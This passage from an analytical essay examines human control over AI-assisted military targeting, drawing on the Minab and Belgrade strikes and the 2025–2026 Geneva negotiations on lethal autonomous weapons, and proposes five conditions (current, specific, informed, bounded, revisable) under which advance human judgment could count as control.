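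Baker's best evidence comes from a study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq by John Fyfe, an American officer. British officers led some shifts in the air operations centre, under stricter rules of engagement, and took longer to weigh the risks. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The slower pace may explain this, but so may the stricter rules, and the British shifts may also have handled different targets. Baker also cites fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders in the same war, none of which killed the intended person. The intelligence was bad, and another week of planning would not obviously have improved it.

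Belgrade fits Baker's argument only in part. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, had demanded 2,000 targets, so there was pressure for quantity in 1999 too. But the directorate's file spent weeks passing through three CIA meetings and two military headquarters, which gave the people involved time to doubt the location, and almost none of them did. Extra reviews help little if each reviewer relies on the one before. Jon Lindsay, a former naval intelligence officer whom Baker quotes, calls this circular reporting and says that a growing pile of documents "created the illusion of multiple validations".

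CNN's reporting on Minab supports Baker more directly. If commanders bypassed the alerts to save time, the institution had a way to raise doubts and its leaders chose not to use it, a choice they could have made without Maven.

Woodcock and Dorsey accept that the faulty intelligence was old and that AI may not have created it. They argue that AI-enabled systems turned existing errors into strikes so quickly that people had fewer chances to verify anything. On this account, it matters little whether an algorithm misidentified the school, because fast software connected to a neglected database will produce wrong targets even if the software works perfectly.

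A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to compare one old record with recent images and public sources. At the pace of the Kosovo campaign, three analysts could check each day's targets. Checking 1,000 targets for the first day in Iran would take fifty analysts a full working week. At that scale, the checks are no longer routine work for a small team. Somebody has to plan them, and a commander in a hurry may skip them. They would still be a small project for the US military as it prepared for the war, and the US government and Israel chose the starting date.

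But nobody has shown that this strike depended on Maven. The compound was a fixed site that planners could have picked years earlier. The anonymous post *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* suggests that the building had probably been in a contingency plan for war with Iran since before it was a school. If so, a slower campaign with no AI might also have struck it on the first morning. The mechanism that Woodcock and Dorsey describe would do more damage further down the list, among targets that planners would never have reached without the software.

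The three explanations overlap considerably but suggest different remedies. The account from Albergotti's sources suggests using software to check every record, while Baker's argument supports having more people with the time and standing to object. Woodcock and Dorsey's analysis implies that a force should not attack faster than it can verify its targets. These remedies are compatible, and any of them might have saved the school.

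### Why two cases cannot measure the effect of tempo

The Belgrade strike is a serious problem for anyone who treats older practice as a safe standard. The people involved examined one building, by name, over several weeks, rather than merely approving a category of target or trusting a score. Premise 3 of the argument requires this kind of prior judgment. Yet such human control did not stop them from bombing a different building than the one they intended, a mistake that checking a phone book could have prevented.

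Minab does not show that faster targeting has made such mistakes more common, or that they now escape notice more often. Comparing one known mislocated target in 900 over Kosovo with one notorious error in 13,000 over Iran would make the newer system look about fourteen times safer. That conclusion would be unsound, because nobody outside the military knows how many other wrong buildings are among the 13,000. If the error rate had stayed at one in 900, there would be about fourteen such errors, and most would probably have attracted far less attention than a strike on a school full of children.

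People remember both cases because they were disasters, whereas mistakes caught in time did no damage and led to no public inquiry. The effect of tempo depends largely on how often people catch such mistakes. In 1999 an officer came across a doubtful target by chance three days before the attack and nearly stopped it. A chance discovery like this seems less likely at hundreds of targets a day, but the alerts reported in 2026 were a more systematic warning than anything the officer had in 1999.

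The two wars also differed in the number of targets, the software, the kind of error, the state of the databases and the commanders' attitude to risk. A comparison of only two cases cannot separate the effects of these differences.

A force could measure the effect of tempo by drawing a random sample of approved targets from fast days and slow days, having analysts who had not seen the original files check each one again, and counting the mistakes. It could also record how many targets each review rejected, and why. If the fresh checks found equally many bad candidates in both groups, but reviewers had rejected one target in 20 when they had a day for each and only one in 500 when they had a minute, speed would be the likely reason that errors were getting through.

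## Conditions under which prior judgment could count as control

Past practice can serve as a baseline only if an operation can fall short of it. The baseline must therefore consist of things someone can check, such as the age of the information or the number of targets a weapon may strike on one order. Diplomats in Geneva have spent three years drafting a list of such things for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). They meet as a group of governmental experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a result.

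### The limits in the negotiating text

The group worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised repeatedly from 2024 onwards. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so that the use and effects of a weapon comply with international law. The text does not define the phrase, but it lists measures that states should take to achieve it:

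- A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- The people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. They do this partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon may undertake by itself.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a person, for example by learning during the mission.
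- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
- The weapon operates only within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

A separate paragraph prohibits the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

Operators can take most of these measures before launch. They can choose the type of target, draw a boundary on a map, set a timer and cap the number of strikes, and then have nothing more to do with the weapon. The text therefore accepts a good deal of prior judgment. Even deactivation doesn't require a decision after launch, because a self-destruct timer is enough. A timer would have disabled the old landmine, but it would not protect a family that moves into a targeted warehouse an hour before the strike.

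If a weapon mistakes farm vehicles for tanks, a cap of two engagements means it can make that mistake at most twice before somebody can check the results. Without a cap, it might keep repeating the mistake all day. The chair's suggestions at the final session in September 2026 left the cap out. An automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC wanted it restored.

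The ICRC told the same meeting that the measures set no maximum area or time, and that states should not weaken them further or treat them as optional. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Read literally, the limits on area and time would allow a commander to order a drone to hunt radar vehicles across a whole country for a month. The obstacle to such an order is the requirement to anticipate effects. Limits on area and time are therefore adequate only if the commander knows enough about the whole area and period to anticipate the effects.

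Human Rights Watch found another gap in the December text, which tells states to ensure human judgement and control but does not prohibit weapons that inherently lack them. The organization cared more about adding that prohibition than about which phrase the states chose. It also wanted to restore a deleted requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible.

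### Who chose the target

The December text includes a clause under which a weapon can count as autonomous even if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. Without this clause, a state could argue that a person had selected the targets by telling the weapon to look for radars, and that none of the limits therefore applied. Such a weapon may still be under human control, but the state has to show how people control it.

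The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The new characterisation, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers weapons that, together with other technology, can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results without a human operator stepping in.

By then the clause on parameters had gained an exemption. The text does not cover a weapon if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out an attack have themselves determined a specific target or group of targets. In a United Nations transcript from the last day, the chair explains that a "specific group" means something like a particular enemy formation that those people have identified. The text still applies if they have chosen only a category and the weapon identifies which objects belong to it.

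Another United Nations transcript records examples Norway had given earlier in the week. An enemy vehicle with a certain licence plate would be a specific target, and "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" would be a specific group. Three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield would be neither, even if the operator had singled out each of them.

The same distinction between a category and an actual object determines whether premise 3 of the prior-judgment argument is true. The Geneva states have in effect accepted that a person makes the targeting decision by picking out a particular target, not by describing a kind of target.

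They disagreed about whether the timing of that decision matters too. Some delegations wanted the exemption to apply only if people had also determined the moment or the circumstances of the engagement. Israel objected that the essential question was who had determined the target, because once that is done "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human". The prior-judgment argument is most plausible in this form, because it concerns one particular target. Singapore also objected to the added condition, saying that people can only anticipate the circumstances of an attack, not determine them, because the weather may change and the enemy may move. Belgium worried that the text would stop covering a weapon as soon as someone had fixed its target and timing in advance, but an extra condition should make the exemption harder to obtain.

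Israel's point fairly describes who chose the target. But the text's time limits would also not apply to an exempt weapon, so it could attack a building that someone chose years earlier and never checked again. Only the ordinary law of war would then require a new check.

### Whether control may come before selection

In 2025, the chair asked whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people could sometimes exercise control more indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target" (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). He also asked which factors should decide how much control is necessary, and when. That September, delegations were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*).

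By the last session a year later, several governments had in substance accepted indirect control. Canada said that people could act directly or indirectly, "before or during an attack", depending on the circumstances. Israel listed system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon as ways to exercise judgment without continuous supervision. Turkey stated that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia described human control as important but wanted each state to decide its form.

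Singapore gave the best practical reason for relying on prior judgment. It objected to proposed wording under which people would keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout a weapon's operation, because air defences may have only seconds to react, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. This argument is good for defences against incoming missiles but much weaker for a weapon that searches for hours, because somebody then has plenty of time to learn that something is wrong.

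Even the ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. In its view, people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. That sounds softer than its position in 2019, when it called supervision a minimum requirement, but the reference to a specific attack is still a substantial restriction. Bangladesh accepted indirect control but warned that it must not become "merely remote or procedural".

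In its statement to the same session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to keep both the limits set before launch and the ability to deactivate a weapon afterwards, but it did not ask for constant supervision either. It also wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control".

That request concerned the chair's late proposal to replace "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old order might suggest ongoing human control over a weapon. Britain also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a force needs. A boundary programmed into a drone, for instance, controls where it flies without anyone steering it. Greece could accept the new order because the text made clear that people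 exercise the control. The new order seems to have prevailed, since the chair described a requirement of control and human judgment when he presented the adopted report.

These answers give little support to the view that control must always be exercised at the time of the attack. They differ on how strict the conditions should be for an earlier judgment to count as control.

### The Review Conference and the US-China understanding

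Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch likewise found in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference considered the report in November 2026. During the conference, the ICRC warned states to act immediately to preserve "meaningful human control", the phrase the December text had avoided. The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to the legal news site Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98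 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, but a mandate required consensus.

The 128 parties gave the expert group another two years instead. The group is to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward", and it does commit states to producing a text. But this process will not make the limits on area, duration and engagements binding for at least two years, so a force that wants them in the meantime will have to write them into its own rules.

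The reported understanding between the United States and China is vaguer. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that the agreement was not in any written statement after the talks. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) China's account, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

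Prior judgment alone could satisfy Bessent's version. A general who approves a class of targets in March is, in a loose sense, involved in every strike on that class in April. "Always" might mean that a person has to take part in each decision to attack, which would exclude the general's blanket approval but still include an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. The Chinese wording seems more demanding, because something that is always under control should stay under control after launch. Neither version specifies what the person has to know or be able to stop.

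### What the Geneva text does not cover

Most AI-assisted targeting falls outside the Geneva text. Software that flags a building does not engage it, and an officer's approval of the attack counts as human intervention, however little the officer understands about the target. Under this wording, a force might avoid the limits on area, duration and engagements by having a person press an "approve" button.

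On the last day, the chair stressed that whether the text covers a system depends on what the system can do, not what it was designed for. A weapon that can also attack without approval therefore seems to remain covered even while a person approves each strike.

The new wording might also cover some software. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted report refers to components "operating together". In the post for EJIL: Talk!, Sari argues that the looser phrase could cover sensors and programs that are not weapons, simply because they may feed into a targeting cycle that includes an autonomous weapon. A program that suggests targets to an officer might then count as part of a weapon system if it could also send them directly to an armed drone. The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing, and Sari finds it unclear whether states intended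 the wider reading.

Some measures in the December text would suit decision-support software with little change, including steps against automation bias, screens that people can understand, and training in what a system can and cannot do. The limits on scale need more adaptation. For targeting software, a cap on engagements might become a cap on how many targets one officer may approve in an hour.

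### An illustration: how a target list goes stale

Suppose a force has a list of 1,000 sites, all correctly described when staff last checked them, and 1 percent of sites change use each year. After one year, about 10 entries are wrong. After ten years, the expected share of unchanged sites is 0.99^10, or about 90.4 percent, so about 96 entries are wrong. If staff rechecked every site after five years, as the DIA's reported interval of three to five years would allow, about 49 entries would be wrong just before the check.

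The figures show that a target list can become badly out of date even if nobody makes a mistake, and that regular checks limit the errors. The signature on a target file is therefore a poor guide to the file's reliability. If an officer had signed 1,000 entries ten years ago, all of them correct at the time, 96 would now be wrong.

These figures do not estimate how many wrong entries a real list contains, because the 1 percent annual rate of change is invented and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.1 percent a year, about 10 sites would change in ten years, and at 3 percent about 263 would. Not every change matters, since a barracks that becomes an ammunition store is still a military objective, while one that becomes a clinic is not. The calculation also applies the same rate to every site, though a missile silo is far less likely to change use than an office block.

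That last difference supports a proposal in ICRC (2026), a working paper for the final session, to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The ICRC explained to delegates that objects which are military only because of their use, purpose or location are more likely to be civilian by the time a weapon strikes. The entry for the school in Minab went out of date because a building, unlike a tank, can become a school.

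### An illustration: how long a reviewer has

If 50 reviewers face 1,000 proposed targets an hour, which was the stated goal for Maven in 2024, each target can get three minutes of one person's time. If the rules require two people to look at every target separately, each of them has 90 seconds. Allowing half an hour of one person's time per target would require 500 reviewers, or a limit of 100 targets an hour for the original 50.

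The time spent on each target limits how much attention it can get. If the force's own procedure lists checks that take twenty minutes, a headquarters that spends three minutes on each target cannot be carrying them all out, even if its officers sign that they have.

But the average can mislead. If 900 of the targets are simple and take one minute each, the reviewers have 21 minutes for each of the other 100. Three minutes may also be plenty when analysts have studied a site for weeks and the reviewer only has to confirm that nothing has changed, as Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow for planned targets, but it is very little if the reviewer is the first person to look at the evidence. More time with the file doesn't help if the file leaves out a crucial fact. The CIA held three meetings on its target in Belgrade without discovering that the building was the Chinese embassy.

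The hourly goal is also much faster than the pace reported from Iran, where forces attacked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 50 reviewers had each worked one eight-hour shift that day, they would have had 24 minutes per target. Nobody has published the real number of reviewers, so this example is not evidence of how carefully anyone worked. A parliament or an investigator should ask how many reviewers there were, how many hours they worked and how many targets they reviewed.

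### Five conditions

These arguments and cases suggest five conditions under which a judgment made in advance could count as control over an attack. The judgment should be:

- **Current.** Someone has checked the target against information recent enough that it probably still holds. In Minab, the record had outlived the facts. The acceptable age depends on the target, and might be minutes for a truck and weeks for a bunker.
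- **Specific.** A person has judged this object, or this particular group of objects, and not only a category. The chair drew this line on 4 September.
- **Informed.** The people who approve the attack can see the evidence and know how the system tends to go wrong. In a United Nations transcript, Australia asks for systems to be predictable and explainable enough "to inform the human judgment". The Belgrade reviewers failed this condition without any AI, because none of them asked how the officer had located the building.
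- **Bounded.** The order limits the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, as the December text proposes, and these limits are no wider than the commander's knowledge.
- **Revisable.** Someone can call off the attack if the facts change, and the news can reach that person in time. Article 57's duty to cancel has little effect otherwise. In Belgrade, the officer with doubts got through when the bomber was already in the air.

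An operation can fail any of these conditions. An officer who approves a flagged building after seeing only its coordinates and a score has made a judgment that is neither specific nor informed. An attack using the same software would meet the conditions if an analyst looked at last week's images, read the original reports and found out who uses the building, and the crew stayed in radio contact until release.

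When a weapon finds its own targets, the prior judgment cannot be specific in the ordinary sense. Tight bounds can make up for this only where someone has recently looked at the whole area and knows what is in it. Keeping the judgment revisable requires little when only seconds pass before the strike, because little can change in that time. But if an air-defence gun stays in automatic mode for hours, its crew must be able to switch it off when they learn that a friendly aircraft is coming.

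One objection to these conditions is that checking old records takes up analysts' time, and a target may escape while they work. Some lawful attacks would never happen, and a force's own soldiers might be killed by an enemy gun that could have been destroyed earlier. An enemy that accepts no such conditions would gain an advantage.

Final checks take work, but some targets require much more than others. A force has to make the final check only on targets it is about to attack, and software can do much of the comparison between old records and new images. Delay is most dangerous with incoming missiles, which are usually easy to identify. The targets that take the most work to check are mostly buildings in inhabited places, where mistakes kill the most civilians and a day's delay often matters least. If a force still cannot check all its targets, it can attack fewer.

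The other objection is that nobody could verify compliance. Outsiders can count missile launchers by satellite but cannot see how long an officer looked at a file. A government could announce that it had adopted all five conditions and then ignore them, and a hurried officer could open the images, wait three minutes and approve without examining them.

Records would help with this. A targeting system can log the date of the last check, what the approving officer opened, how many targets each reviewer rejected and who could have stopped the attack. Britain explained to the Geneva group that "traceable", in its technical sense, refers to this kind of ability to reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's output. Human Rights Watch therefore had good reason to want the word back in the text, although Britain thought "explainability" would be clearer. A force could also test its reviewers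 by slipping known false targets into the queue and counting how many they caught, which would expose the officer who only waits.

Rival governments would not see these logs, and a government that has done something wrong may keep them secret. The Pentagon has yet to publish its findings on Minab. But the law of war already depends on judgments that enemies cannot inspect, such as whether an attack is proportionate, and states have not abandoned it for that reason. The logs would be most useful inside a force, where a commander could use them to find out on the second day of a campaign that reviewers were approving everything they saw.
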